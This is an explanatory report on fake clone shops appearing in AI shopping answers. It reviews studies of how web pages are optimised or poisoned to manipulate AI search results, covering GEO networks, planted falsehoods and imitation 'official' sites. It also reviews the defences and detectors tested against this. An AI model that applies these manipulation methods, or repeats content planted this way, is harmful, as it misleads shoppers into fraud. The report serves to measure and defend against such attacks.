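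OpenAI made the third test possible when it deleted the clones, which changed the search results without changing the model. Ask Silver is well placed to run this test because it has the original questions and answers. It would need to look for the specific addresses OpenAI deleted, because fraudsters can put up a new clone under another name. It should also use an account with no saved memories, because these could alter the search queries. Both rounds of questions should fall on the same side of 24 June 2026, when OpenAI updated the Instant model. Otherwise, the model would have changed as well as the index.

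If a deleted address came back, it might have come from an outside search provider rather than from what the model had learned. ChatGPT sometimes uses such providers, and in workspaces for businesses and universities OpenAI may send queries to Microsoft's Bing. Deleting a page from OpenAI's index does not delete it from Bing's, and OpenAI has not said whether it also blocks the clones when another provider returns them. The log would show whether a search had returned the address.

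Later tests don't settle the question either. In November 2026 Landymore reported that ChatGPT was still showing shoppers risky sites, including some that imitated retailers still in business. But that test covered about 151 brands and did not track the addresses OpenAI had deleted in June.

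## Whether scammers are writing pages for AI systems

If ChatGPT found the fake shops through web search, the fraudsters may have designed them to be found that way. Or they may have built ordinary clone shops, as fraudsters have for years, and ChatGPT's search happened to pick them up. National Trading Standards (NTS) assumed the first explanation when it said that criminals were poisoning AI models to get scam sites recommended.

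Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or arranging web pages so that AI answers are more likely to use them. The name comes from search engine optimisation (SEO), the older practice of getting pages to rank well in search engines such as Google.

### Honest, misleading and fraudulent GEO

A retailer that states its prices and returns policy clearly so that a chatbot can quote them correctly is using GEO honestly. Other businesses use it to mislead, by making false claims about a real product or passing off advertising as independent advice. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes a cannabis gummy brand that got AI to call its products "free from side effects". GEO becomes fraudulent when the page exists to steal from people, as a clone shop does.

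The methods can be the same in all these cases. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, say that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, had already encountered this problem when they found that models favour text that closely fits the user's request. Search marketers have long considered writing such text good practice. Someone might have to check whether a page's claims are true before calling it manipulative.

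A clone shop is a fraud however its pages are written, so nobody needs to establish whether scammers wrote them for AI systems before taking it down. The scammers' intentions are hard to judge because a page that suits AI search may just be well written.

### How AI search handles traditional search spam

Fraudsters and spammers have manipulated ordinary search engines for decades, using deceptive methods known as black-hat SEO. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested whether these methods also work on AI search. They put 11,800 search terms into Google, looked for spam among the top 50 results for each, and selected 1,000 spam pages of five kinds. Then they gave the matching search terms, three times each, to nine AI search systems: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, a smaller commercial service called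 Komo and five open-source systems.

A system could stop a spam page at three stages. It could decide not to search, search without retrieving the page, or retrieve the page but leave it out of the answer's references.

| Stage | Spam stopped, of what reached this stage | Spam stopped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Retrieving pages | 98.2% | 98.48% |
| Writing the answer | 85.2% | 99.78% |

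The figures are averages across the systems. The last one comes from multiplying the shares that got past each stage:

1 − (0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148) ≈ 99.78%

Later publications quote different figures from this study. Netcraft uses 99.78%, which covers all three stages, while *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) uses 98.2%, which covers retrieval alone. Both are correct, but they are averages, and results vary by system. The same multiplication for Komo, the weakest system, gives about 1.6% of the spam getting through, while ChatGPT let none through.

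This is a good result for AI search, but it may not apply to clone shops. The researchers had picked pages that were already succeeding on Google, so almost any search engine that ranked pages differently would have looked resistant to spam. In a further experiment, they put the AI systems' reworded queries into Google, and 98.16% failed to bring up the original spam page. This suggests that much of the spam depended on the exact wording of a search, and that the AI systems often avoided it by changing the words rather than by recognising spam.

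Rewording a query would do much less against a clone of Russell & Bromley, because any sensible query for the brand's handbags would still contain the brand's name, which appears throughout the clone's pages. The spam in the study, by contrast, came from searches for illicit goods and services or for trending topics that were often unrelated to the page.

ChatGPT's perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks, because it did not search the web for 75.8% of the queries. It refused about three in ten of those on safety grounds and treated the rest as statements rather than requests. Someone who asks for popular handbags would get neither response. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini, which is much older than the models behind ChatGPT in 2026.

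### Pages made for AI search

Chen, Hong and colleagues then put up 450 test websites promoting invented brands, in nine groups of 50. They adapted seven groups to AI search, each in a different way, used a traditional spam method on the eighth and left the ninth plain. According to the paper's summary, two of the seven adaptations doubled the manipulation rate compared with the baseline.

The experiment compared adapted test pages with plain ones. The researchers told each system to search only their own web domain, then counted which of their pages it used. On Perplexity, for example, plain pages made up 7.29% of the test pages retrieved, and the most successful group made up 28.12%. The experiment therefore shows which test pages a system uses most when no others are available, but not how often it would choose an adapted page over genuine pages on the open web, and its figures can't be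 compared with the 99.78%.

The doubling also did not hold on every system. On two of the seven that took part, one of the two successful adaptations did worse than a plain page. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open any of the test sites, so the experiment doesn't show how easily GEO would work on them.

Later accounts of the study tend to omit these limits. Li and colleagues cite it as showing that manipulation aimed at AI succeeds where traditional spam is filtered out. Netcraft, which warns that scammers will increasingly use GEO, draws much the same conclusion. The study supports a weaker claim, that some ways of writing a page work better in AI search than others and that a fraudster could find out which.

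### A GEO network in use

There is much better evidence that people already do this commercially. Tang, Wang and colleagues (*GEOHUNTER*, 2026) bought two articles promoting a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO firm. They started from the accounts that published the articles, searched for others promoting the same clients in a coordinated way, and found a network on three Chinese publishing platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion.

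These accounts had almost no readers. On Bilibili, the platform with the fullest data, the median account had nine followers. The articles were evidently meant for search engines and AI assistants to find. Articles that ranked or recommended products grew from 16% of the promotions on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese AI assistants were adding web search.

The researchers then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, for recommendations in product categories that the network was targeting. The share of cited pages that came from the network depends on how strictly one counts:

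- 4.5% were by an account known to belong to the network.
- 7.2% were by such an account, or appeared to be copies of the network's articles.
- 20% met one of those tests or merely named the client, so this figure includes genuine coverage.

The figures for ChatGPT were 0%, 0% and 16%. The researchers tested older models through a developer interface and asked about the Chinese market, so these figures don't reliably show what a British shopper would see.

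Being cited did not guarantee a recommendation. In a larger set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in the same categories in 68%. Clients that published more were no more likely to be named. One bicycle maker had 188 accounts promoting it, and many called it the "king" of a supposed hierarchy of brands. Baidu's assistant repeated the hierarchy in two of three attempts, but Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

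Almost all of this is misleading rather than fraudulent GEO. For the smaller brands that the researchers studied most closely, 96% of the promotions were for ordinary goods and services. The closest thing to a clone shop was a set of 335 accounts that mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. Tang and colleagues judged these to be a separate operation and excluded them, so the study doesn't show whether the fake hotlines reached AI answers. It does show that a fraudster could probably buy GEO services.

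In March 2026, a national television programme in China showed a GEO service getting a fictitious product recommended within days. The country's internet regulator then listed malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning. NTS also uses the language of poisoning.

### Hot dogs and an invented company

A page with little competition may not need much optimisation. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself first, based on a contest he had made up. He told Scientific American that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, and Gizmodo later found that Google and ChatGPT had stopped presenting it as fact.

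Hardly anyone had written about the subject before, so Germain's page was the obvious source. When a Business Insider reporter wrote an article to claim the title for herself, the AI answer she got still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had by then written about his claim, even though the BBC had called it false.

After the real Russell & Bromley website closed, an ordinary clone could have benefited from a similar lack of competition.

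The marketing firm Fractl tested the next step, in which a model has the search results and decides what to recommend. Most models included its invented company, described earlier, in their answers. Fractl's *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the company in 56% to 65% of runs. Claude Fable 5 listed it in 31%, although ConsumerAffairs had described that model as consistently leaving it out.

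Fractl also tried telling the models to recommend only companies they were confident existed. Eight of the nine then listed the fake company in at most 4% of runs, though some also became more cautious about real but little-known companies. Fractl sells tools based on this research and wrote the search results itself, but the effect is so large that the instruction very probably helps.

It would help much less against a clone. Russell & Bromley exists, and a model could correctly assign high confidence to that while linking to the wrong website. The model would have to check the address, which Fractl did not test.

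A genuine website doesn't always stop AI systems from using false information about a brand either. In a later phase of its test with an invented paperweight brand, Ahrefs planted conflicting stories about the brand around the web. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, almost every AI platform used some of the false information even though the brand's official site denied it. But the brand was new and unknown, so its official site lacked the standing of Dunelm's.

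### Whether software can detect GEO

If software could reliably recognise text written to influence AI, someone could use it to check whether the clone shops contain such text. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 ways of changing a product description to make a language model rank the product higher, using 729 products and other items. On their main test model, the strongest method moved items up an average of between one and two places in a list of ten, and took 24% of items to first place.

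They then asked another language model to judge whether each description was trying to influence a ranking system. For every method that worked reasonably well, the judge tended to score the altered text higher than the original. Those scores are less useful in a working filter, which needs a cutoff. When the cutoff was set so that the judge wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions, it caught about three-quarters of the changes made by some methods but only 10% of those made by another. At that error rate, it would wrongly flag 60,000 of a million honest product pages. A simple filter for promotional words caught a different selection of changes. Using both filters together caught more, but it raised the false alarms to 10% and still missed some effective changes.

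Zheng and colleagues tested whether optimised web pages could get false claims into a model's answers. For each of 247 questions, they took a genuine web page and made two optimised versions, one that kept the facts and one that added a falsehood. They gave a model the false version along with four untouched pages. With no defence, the falsehood got into the answer 55.7% of the time, counting a partial success as half. The best of three existing safety tools reduced that by 3.2 percentage points. A detector the researchers trained for the purpose reduced it by 26.5 points, or nearly half.

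The three existing tools did not check whether the claims on a page were true. Two of them screen for harmful content, which doesn't include a false statement in a polite, well-organised article. The third checks whether the answer agrees with the pages the model was given, so a falsehood passes if one of those pages contains it. A handbag price taken from a clone shop would pass both kinds of check.

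Li and colleagues report the best results so far. Their defence ranks suspect pages lower before the model sees them and guides the model in using the rest. It reduced the average success rate of seven GEO methods from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the models still used 94.12% of the honest evidence.

All these defences rely on a page's text. A clone shop may have copied its text word for word from the real retailer, in which case nothing in the writing would show that its claim to be Russell & Bromley is false.

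### What would show that the Ask Silver clones were aimed at AI

The best evidence would be the scammers' own records, such as a payment to a GEO firm or messages about getting into ChatGPT's answers. Police might find these on a seized computer, but outside researchers would probably have to rely on the websites.

Comparing the clones with archived copies of the real Russell & Bromley site could be a first step in finding out whether the fraudsters wrote for AI systems. If they added text that was of little use to shoppers but closely matched the questions people ask chatbots, that would suggest they had AI in mind. Text that appears on both sites would be weak evidence, because real retailers also use generative engine optimisation (GEO), and anyone who copies their pages copies the optimisation too.

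Researchers could also look for pages on other sites that promoted the clones, as Tang and colleagues did with the Chinese network. If a group of accounts with no readers all began recommending "russellbromleyonlineuk" in the same week, that would be strong evidence of a campaign, though the campaign might have been aimed at Google as well as ChatGPT.

Someone could distinguish between those two possibilities by putting the same shopping question to ordinary search engines. If the clones ranked well there too, there would be no need to assume that anyone had designed them for AI. The test would need many repetitions because AI answers vary a lot. ConsumerAffairs reports that in another Fractl study, about half of the recommended brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice.

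No one has published any of this evidence for the Ask Silver clones. The features that NTS and Ask Silver described, such as the large discounts, are typical of clone shops, including the fake Wilko shops that relied on Facebook advertisements. So the Russell & Bromley clones were most likely ordinary clone shops that AI search also found.

The Dunelm case is less clear because a clone would have had to compete with the real website. GEO is one possible explanation for how it managed to, but a fake shop may not need GEO to do this. AI search also recommended a fake Kohl's shop while the real one was online, and Netcraft hasn't shown that anybody wrote that shop's pages for AI. The best place to look for signs of GEO in the Dunelm case would be "duneilmuk".

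The fraudsters may be thinking about AI now, even if they weren't when they built these shops. If AI recommendations brought in as many visitors as NTS and Ask Silver said, the fraudsters could have seen that in their traffic figures.

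## How often AI answers link to scam shops

Ask Silver showed that ChatGPT could link to clone shops, but its report did not show how often this happened. National Trading Standards (NTS) implied that it was common. Two companies have since counted bad links across thousands of AI answers. Podqi found a risky site in about 9% of the answers it collected, and Netcraft found a malicious link in 1.7%.

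These figures could support the argument that Ask Silver found a small part of a large problem, or that such links are rare and getting rarer. The gap between 9% and 1.7% probably comes mostly from differences in what each company counted and what it asked. A reasonable estimate is that a few in every hundred answers about where to buy a particular brand recommend a site the shopper should avoid. There is little evidence yet on whether that share is falling.

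### Podqi's test of 151 brands

Podqi is a San Francisco company founded in 2024. According to Stanford Law School's directory entry, *Podqi*, the company uses AI to find intellectual property infringements, get them taken down and claim compensation for past ones.

In September 2026 Podqi asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock, Stüssy and Le Creuset. The fullest press account is Antipov's (2026) *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, on the Russian site SecurityLab. Podqi asked the chatbots to find each brand's online shops, other sellers and regional websites. According to Landymore, the questions included which websites were best for buying the brand and whether it shipped internationally. Ask Silver, by contrast, had asked ChatGPT for handbags, and the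 answers included links to shops.

Podqi collected 6,795 answers over two rounds, or 45 per brand. If it asked all three tools the same number of questions, each tool answered 15 per brand, or 2,265 in total.

Perplexity gave a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Podqi counted every mention of a risky site, even when the chatbot was telling the shopper to stay away from it. Out of every 1,000 answers, about 90 mentioned such a site:

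- About 51 recommended it as a place to shop (57% of the 90).
- About 31 gave it without comment (34%).
- About 8 warned the shopper against it (9%).

About 5% of all answers recommended a risky site, and about 8% either recommended one or showed one without a warning. The 8% may be the better measure of danger, because people who ask where to buy a brand will usually take a shop named in the answer as a suggestion.

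ChatGPT gave most of the warnings. Antipov makes clear that it warned shoppers in 24% of the responses that contained a risky site, though Landymore gives the figure as 24% of its responses. If the tools answered equal numbers of questions, ChatGPT gave about 43 of the roughly 55 warnings in the whole test, and Perplexity and Gemini together warned shoppers in only about 3% of their risky answers. Even so, ChatGPT did worse than Gemini overall. It showed a risky site without a warning in about 6% of its answers, while Gemini showed one, with or without a warning, in 4%.

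### What counted as a risky site

Podqi included shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains (web addresses their owners no longer use). Only the brand impersonators are clone shops like those in the Ask Silver case.

One of them was a fake Stüssy shop at "us-stussy". Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that Perplexity, when asked where to buy the brand's clothing, called this the official website and "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items". This is worse than the bare source links Ask Silver described, because it implies that the site has already been checked and so gives a careful shopper less reason to check the address.

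A counterfeit seller poses a different risk because it may well send the customer something, but not the real product. It is also harder to identify from its website, since an unauthorised reseller of genuine goods can look much the same. Podqi's category covers suspected counterfeits, so some of the sellers in it may have been honest.

An abandoned domain can't take anyone's money, but Podqi is concerned that a fraudster could register it later. A shopper following an old chatbot answer would then reach a working fake shop. This could easily happen after a retailer collapses. Next bought Russell & Bromley's domain names along with the brand, but a failed company without a buyer may let its domains lapse.

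Neither Antipov nor Landymore says how the risky answers divided among the three kinds of site. The 5% is therefore an upper limit on how often the chatbots recommended a clone shop that Podqi had recognised, and the true share could be much lower. The description of Landymore's article nonetheless says that chatbots recommend "obvious scam websites", and Antipov's headline says they send buyers to fake shops. Both claims would be fair for the Stüssy example, but not for everything in the 9%.

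Focal News reports a much higher figure from Podqi, saying that more than 18% of the chatbots' answers "drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website". That is twice the 9% overall rate in the other accounts and higher than the rate for Perplexity, the worst of the three tools, so it can't be an average of the same results. It might include pages that a chatbot read but did not show, or "invalid" might cover dead addresses that the lower figure leaves out. The 9% figure is easier to trust because it fits the other published numbers. The rates for the three tools average exactly 9%, and it falls between the rates for the two rounds, 12% and 7%.

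### Regional websites and smaller brands

The chatbots did much worse on questions about international delivery and regional websites, giving risky addresses in 16% of their answers. Sometimes they made up regional shops for brands that had none.

Many brands sell worldwide from one website, so a search for a brand's British or American shop may have no genuine page to find. Clone shops turn up instead because their operators often put place names in their web addresses, as in "russellbromleyonlineuk", "duneilmuk" and "us-stussy". Anna Jones of Ask Silver thought the Russell & Bromley clones had benefited from the closure of the real site. Clones have the same advantage when someone asks about a regional shop that never existed, even if the brand is thriving. Shoppers outside a brand's home country are probably more at risk, because they have more reason to ask about regional shops.

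The result also means that Podqi's overall rate of 9% depends heavily on its mix of questions. The rate for non-regional questions would be about 5.5% if a third of the questions were regional, and about 2% if half were. Real shoppers probably ask about regional websites less than a third of the time, in which case 9% overstates how often they would see links to scam shops.

Podqi found risky links about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones. If its list was evenly divided between the two, the rates would be roughly 6% for well-known brands and 12% for smaller ones. A small brand has fewer genuine pages for a clone to compete with, and its real address will appear less often in a model's training data. Russell & Bromley was a fairly small retailer even before it collapsed. Dunelm is much better known in Britain, so its clones are harder to explain this way.

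An average also doesn't show how the risk is spread across brands. About 610 answers in the test contained a risky site. Each brand accounted for 45 answers, so those 610 could have come from as few as 14 brands for which every answer was risky, or from all 151 brands with about four risky answers each. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. If the risky answers were concentrated in a few brands, most shoppers would be safe, but those brands' customers would be in serious trouble. The Ask Silver case looks closer to this pattern, at least for Russell & Bromley, where a single ordinary question produced several fraudulent links.

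### Whether the rate is falling

The share of answers that included a risky site fell from 12% in Podqi's first round to 7% in its second. This is the main evidence that the problem is shrinking, but it is weak because both rounds took place in September.

The drop is too big to be ordinary variation between one answer and the next. But the two rounds may not have asked the same things. For the overall rate to come out at 9%, the second round must have supplied about 60% of the answers:

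0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 7% = 9%

The rounding leaves some uncertainty, but the number of questions also suggests that the rounds differed in size, because fifteen questions per brand and tool can't be divided into two equal rounds. Six questions in the first round and nine in the second would fit all the published numbers. If Podqi added questions for the second round, and the new ones were less often about regional websites, the rate could have fallen without any improvement in the chatbots.

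It is also possible that the chatbots improved, or that some of the sites went offline. In a second round of about 4,000 answers, a drop from 12% to 7% means about 200 fewer risky answers. If each bad site tended to appear in five answers, removing about 40 sites would explain the drop. OpenAI removed from its search index the clones that Ask Silver had reported, so such a drop is plausible, though it would last only until new clones replaced the old ones.

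As of 15 November 2026, Spokeo, which compiles data about people and businesses, had counted 65 fake shops copying 60 brands, including UGG, Converse and L.L. Bean. Focal News reports that fraudsters can now build such a site in hours instead of days or weeks. Spokeo's co-founder Harrison Tang blames AI tools, which he told CBS News make "building websites so much easier" (*Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, 2026). He also said that platforms try not to send people to the fakes but struggle to keep up with the number of new ones.

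Spokeo counted shops on the web rather than in AI answers, and it published only one count, so its data can't show that the problem is growing. Podqi's two rounds can't show that it is shrinking, either. Measuring a trend would require asking the same questions about the same brands every month for perhaps a year, with the same definition of a risky site.

### Netcraft's test of login questions

In its June 2026 test, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot about login pages rather than shops. The questions covered several of the world's largest banks and retail brands, and a typical one was how to access an account with the brand online. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. Netcraft counted a link as malicious only if it led to a live site under an attacker's control.

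In one case, the first link in Copilot's answer led to a copy of the login page of Wells Fargo, a large American bank. The page's address contained the misspelling "wellfargoss". Many people will click the first link without looking at the rest.

Malicious links made up 0.28% of all the links and appeared in 1.7% of the answers. These two figures describe the same result, and the first looks much smaller only because each answer contained about seven links:

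20,706 ÷ 2,905 ≈ 7.1 links per answer

If the malicious links had been scattered at random, the chance that an answer contained at least one would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.0028)^7.1 ≈ 2.0%

There were about 58 malicious links in about 49 answers, because some answers contained more than one.

Which figure is more useful depends on how many links people open. Someone who opened one link at random would reach a malicious site about once in 360 tries, while someone who opened every link would reach one in about 1 of every 59 answers. Most users probably fall between the two, though both averages understate the risk when a bad link is at the top of the list, as in the Wells Fargo case.

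The estimate is also fairly rough because it is based on only about 49 bad answers. Sampling error alone would put the true rate for these questions between about 1.2% and 2.2%. The real uncertainty is larger because Netcraft asked many questions about a limited number of brands, and one persistent phishing site could account for several of the bad answers.

Perplexity also returned the most malicious results in Netcraft's test, though Netcraft doesn't give a rate for each tool. Two companies using different questions and definitions found the same tool to be the worst, so that finding is more reliable than any of the percentages.

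### The 34% from 2025

An older Netcraft figure is far higher but easy to misuse. In its 2025 test of AI assistants without web search, Netcraft found that 34% of the web addresses the assistants gave did not belong to the brand in the question, and most of those addresses were not in use.

The 34% from the 2025 test and the 1.7% from the 2026 test do not show whether AI answers became safer or more dangerous, because they measure different things. The 2025 figure is the share of cited websites that the brand did not control. That test mainly found unused addresses. The 2026 test found dozens of malicious links, and its figure is the share of answers that linked to a live criminal site.

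### Why Podqi's rate is five times Netcraft's

The two 2026 tests measured different things:

| | Podqi, September 2026 | Netcraft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity |
| Questions | Where to buy a brand, including regional sites | How to log in to an account |
| Brands | 151, large and small | Several of the largest banks and retailers |
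| Bad result | Impersonators, suspected counterfeits, abandoned domains | Live malicious sites |
| Rate | 9% of answers | 1.7% of answers, 0.28% of links |

Podqi's 9% is a share of answers, so it should be compared with Netcraft's 1.7% of answers rather than its 0.28% of links, and that gap is still large. If Podqi's answers also contained about seven links each, with the bad ones scattered at random, 9% of answers would correspond to about 1.3% of links.

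Different definitions of a bad site could explain the whole gap between Netcraft's rate and Podqi's. The two rates would be about the same if Netcraft would have classed the sites in only one in five of Podqi's risky answers as malicious. That is quite possible, because counterfeit sellers and dead addresses could make up much of Podqi's count.

The questions also made a difference. A bank has one correct login page, and a very large number of genuine pages point to it. A question about who else sells a brand prompts the chatbot to look beyond the official site, where the fakes are. Netcraft also chose some of the world's biggest brands, and Podqi found that well-known brands did about twice as well as others. If the figure for Podqi's well-known brands is roughly 6%, Netcraft would have to class a little over a quarter of those answers as malicious for the rates to match.

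All these differences push Podqi's rate up and Netcraft's down, so the two results don't conflict. But the published figures don't show how much each difference contributed. Someone could find out by rerunning Podqi's questions and applying Netcraft's definition to the answers.

The most relevant rate for the Ask Silver case would be the share of ordinary shopping answers that link to a clone shop, which neither figure measures exactly. Netcraft's includes bank phishing pages, and Podqi's, though closer, includes sites that are not clones. For questions like Podqi's, the rate of clone shops is probably above Netcraft's 1.7%, because the questions are harder and the brands smaller. It must be below 9% unless Podqi missed many fakes.

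### The companies' interests

Podqi and Netcraft both sell protection against the problem they measured. Podqi's customers lose sales to counterfeiters as well as to clone shops, so a definition that includes both suits its business, though a shopper may care much more about losing the money altogether than about receiving a counterfeit. Netcraft's report ends by advising brands to look for scams aimed at AI search and have them removed, a service Netcraft offers.

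Commercial interest is more likely to affect what a company counts and which number it puts first than to make it invent results. Netcraft published the 0.28% figure, which a company that wanted an alarming result could have left out. Podqi's breakdown lets readers subtract the answers that warned the shopper. However, Netcraft does not name all the brands it tested or say how many there were, which makes its result difficult to repeat.

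The AI companies have the opposite interest. Antipov reports that Google and OpenAI said they were still improving the accuracy of their answers and their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity said it had done well in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate. But a tool can score well on general accuracy and still be bad at spotting fake shops. Antipov reports no competing count from any of the three companies.

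### From test answers to real shoppers

Podqi and Netcraft both wrote their own questions. Netcraft says that its wording was comparable to what people type when they look for important pages, which is plausible, but neither company sampled the questions that people had really asked. Nor did they measure how many people clicked on a bad link or lost money. The number of victims depends on several things at once:

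victims = questions asked × share of answers that link to a clone × share of people who click × share who then pay

The two tests give a rough estimate of the second term. The other three are unknown, and they could make the same percentage trivial or serious. At a rate of 5%, a million questions like Podqi's would produce about 50,000 answers recommending a risky site.

The formula can also be used to roughly check the claim by NTS and Ask Silver that AI recommendations were sending the clones hundreds of visitors a day. Suppose there were 200 visitors a day and one in ten people who saw a clone clicked on it. If a clone appeared in 5% of answers about the brands, people would have had to ask about them 40,000 times a day, which seems far too many for a shoe shop in administration and one chain of furnishing stores. If a clone appeared in half the answers, 4,000 questions would have been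 enough. The click rate is a guess, but at any reasonable rate, the claim can be true only if people asked a surprising number of questions or clones appeared in answers about these brands far more often than Podqi's average. Such frequent appearances are quite possible for a retailer with no website of its own.

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity could replace much of this guesswork, because they have the questions users actually ask. Any of them could take a random sample of shopping answers, remove users' details, and have an outside group check every shop they link to. If about 2% of shopping answers linked to scam shops, a sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

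## Whether AI answers are riskier than ordinary search results

A shopper who goes back to Google may be no safer, even if a few in every hundred AI shopping answers recommend a bad site, because fraudsters also get clone shops into search results and adverts. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver said the fake sites were appearing on the open web as well as in AI answers. Ask Silver did not publish a comparison of the two.

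The best comparison so far suggests that links from AI search and ordinary search lead to malicious sites at about the same rate. AI answers could still be more dangerous if people trust them more and check them less. Some evidence suggests that people do, but it doesn't come from tests with fake shops.

### What the shopper sees

A search for Russell & Bromley bags in the spring of 2026 would probably have brought up news of the company's collapse on the same page as any clone site. A shopper who saw "administration" in one result and 80% off in the next would have had reason to be suspicious. An AI answer can leave out the news and list only bags, prices and links.

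An AI answer also gives the shopper fewer sites to compare. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that AI search tools cited an average of 3.4 different sites per answer, while Google and Bing listed 7.3 per page. Landymore says that chatbots present their answers as definitive and reveal little about how they reached them, though he accepts that people can manipulate Google too.

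*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows how an AI answer can make a fake website seem authentic. The researchers invented a subject and built an "official" website about it. Three weeks later they put up an imitation at a similar address, with "(Official Website)" in its title and a notice that the original was untrustworthy. When they asked Perplexity about the subject using eight different language models, it treated the imitation as the authentic site and warned users about the original with every model.

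A results page could have listed both sites without indicating which was genuine. But a person would also have had little evidence to judge by, because the subject had no reputation outside the two sites. A fake Dunelm should be harder to pass off this way, since Dunelm has a reputation beyond its own site.

An AI answer can also make a fake shop easier to spot by including information that shoppers would have to work out for themselves from a page of search results. For example, an answer based on news about Russell & Bromley can mention that its online shop has closed. In Podqi's test, ChatGPT warned shoppers about some of the risky sites.

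### The test in which AI search did better

Luo and colleagues also ran the test that is easiest to cite in support of the view that AI search is safer. They presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, but most of the data is from late 2024 and early 2025, so it covers much older systems than shoppers use now. ChatGPT's search, for example, ran on GPT-4o.

The researchers began with about 24,000 web addresses from three services that collect reports of malicious sites: PhishTank, ThreatBook and LevelBlue. After removing sites that were offline or otherwise unsuitable, they had 325 left and picked 100 at random. They had a language model extract five keywords from each site and turn them into an ordinary question. They then entered both the keywords and the questions into seven AI search tools: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Grok, TextCortex and the Chinese assistants Doubao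 and Kimi.

Overall, 47% of the responses contained a malicious link somewhere, and 34% cited malicious content directly in the answer. But every query described a malicious site that the researchers already knew was online, so these figures measure how well the tools avoided such sites and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would come across one. The sites also mostly concerned things like software, streaming and cryptocurrency rather than shops.

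The tools differed a lot in how often they used the malicious links they retrieved. ChatGPT retrieved about three malicious links per keyword query, more than most of the other tools, but used only 13% of them in the text of its answers and left the rest in the list of sources. Perplexity used 71%. Full questions were safer than keywords for most of the tools. For ChatGPT, the share of responses with no malicious links rose from 39% with keywords to 60% with full questions.

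To compare AI tools with ordinary search, Luo and colleagues made 20 new sets of keywords and 20 matching questions, in six languages, from data covering January to early May 2025. They tried all 40 on the seven AI tools and on Google and Bing with safe search turned on. Both search engines returned malicious links for more of the queries than any of the AI tools did. The researchers attribute this to criminals optimising most malicious sites to rank well in traditional search engines.

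One reason not to rely on this result is that the researchers had already reported the malicious links from their earlier tests to the AI companies, which had started to deal with the problem. Luo and colleagues say in their conference slides that the AI tools became safer than the search engines after those reports. So the comparison partly measures how the AI companies responded to a warning. The paper doesn't mention a similar warning to Google or Microsoft about their search engines.

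The comparison also counted only the links in the main text of an AI answer, while it counted every link on the first page of search results. Most of ChatGPT's bad links were in its source list instead of the main text. Ask Silver found its clone shops among ChatGPT's sources, so a count like this one might have missed some of them.

Finally, the search engines showed far more links. The published totals work out at about 18 per results page and 5 per AI answer. Suppose that 2% of all links were malicious, wherever they appeared. The chance of finding at least one would then be:

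AI answer: 1 − 0.98^5.1 ≈ 10%

Results page: 1 − 0.98^18.2 ≈ 31%

A search page with three times as many links as an AI answer would look three times as dangerous, even if every link carried the same risk. That difference matters if a shopper opens every link, but most people open one or two. Some AI answers warned about the malicious links they cited, but 46 of the 280 in this comparison, about one in six, cited one without comment.

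### Malicious links among ordinary questions

Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring what people normally encounter, because they did not start from malicious sites. They gave 55,936 queries, mostly trending topics and related questions from July and August 2025, to six AI search tools and to Google and Bing. They then looked up each cited site on VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of 97 security companies and services, and counted a site as malicious if at least two had flagged it.

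| Search tool | Cited sites flagged as malicious |
|---|---|
| Google | 0.23% |
| Perplexity | 0.23% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.25% |
| Gemini | 0.26% |
| ChatGPT | 0.32% |
| Copilot | 0.34% |
| Grok | 0.34% |
| Bing | 0.42% |

ChatGPT's rate was about 40% higher than Google's but lower than Bing's. All the AI tools fell within the range of the two search engines, so whether AI search looks safer or riskier depends on which search engine it is compared with. When different tools returned malicious sites for the same query, they tended to return the same ones. This supports the view that much of the danger is on the web itself, and that AI tools and search engines both pass it on.

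The study is weak evidence about clone shops because most of its queries were about entertainment, society and sport, and VirusTotal can flag only sites that security companies have noticed. Perplexity tied with Google for the best score in this study but did worst in both Podqi's and Netcraft's 2026 tests, which asked about particular brands, so a tool can evidently do well on general questions and badly on questions about brands.

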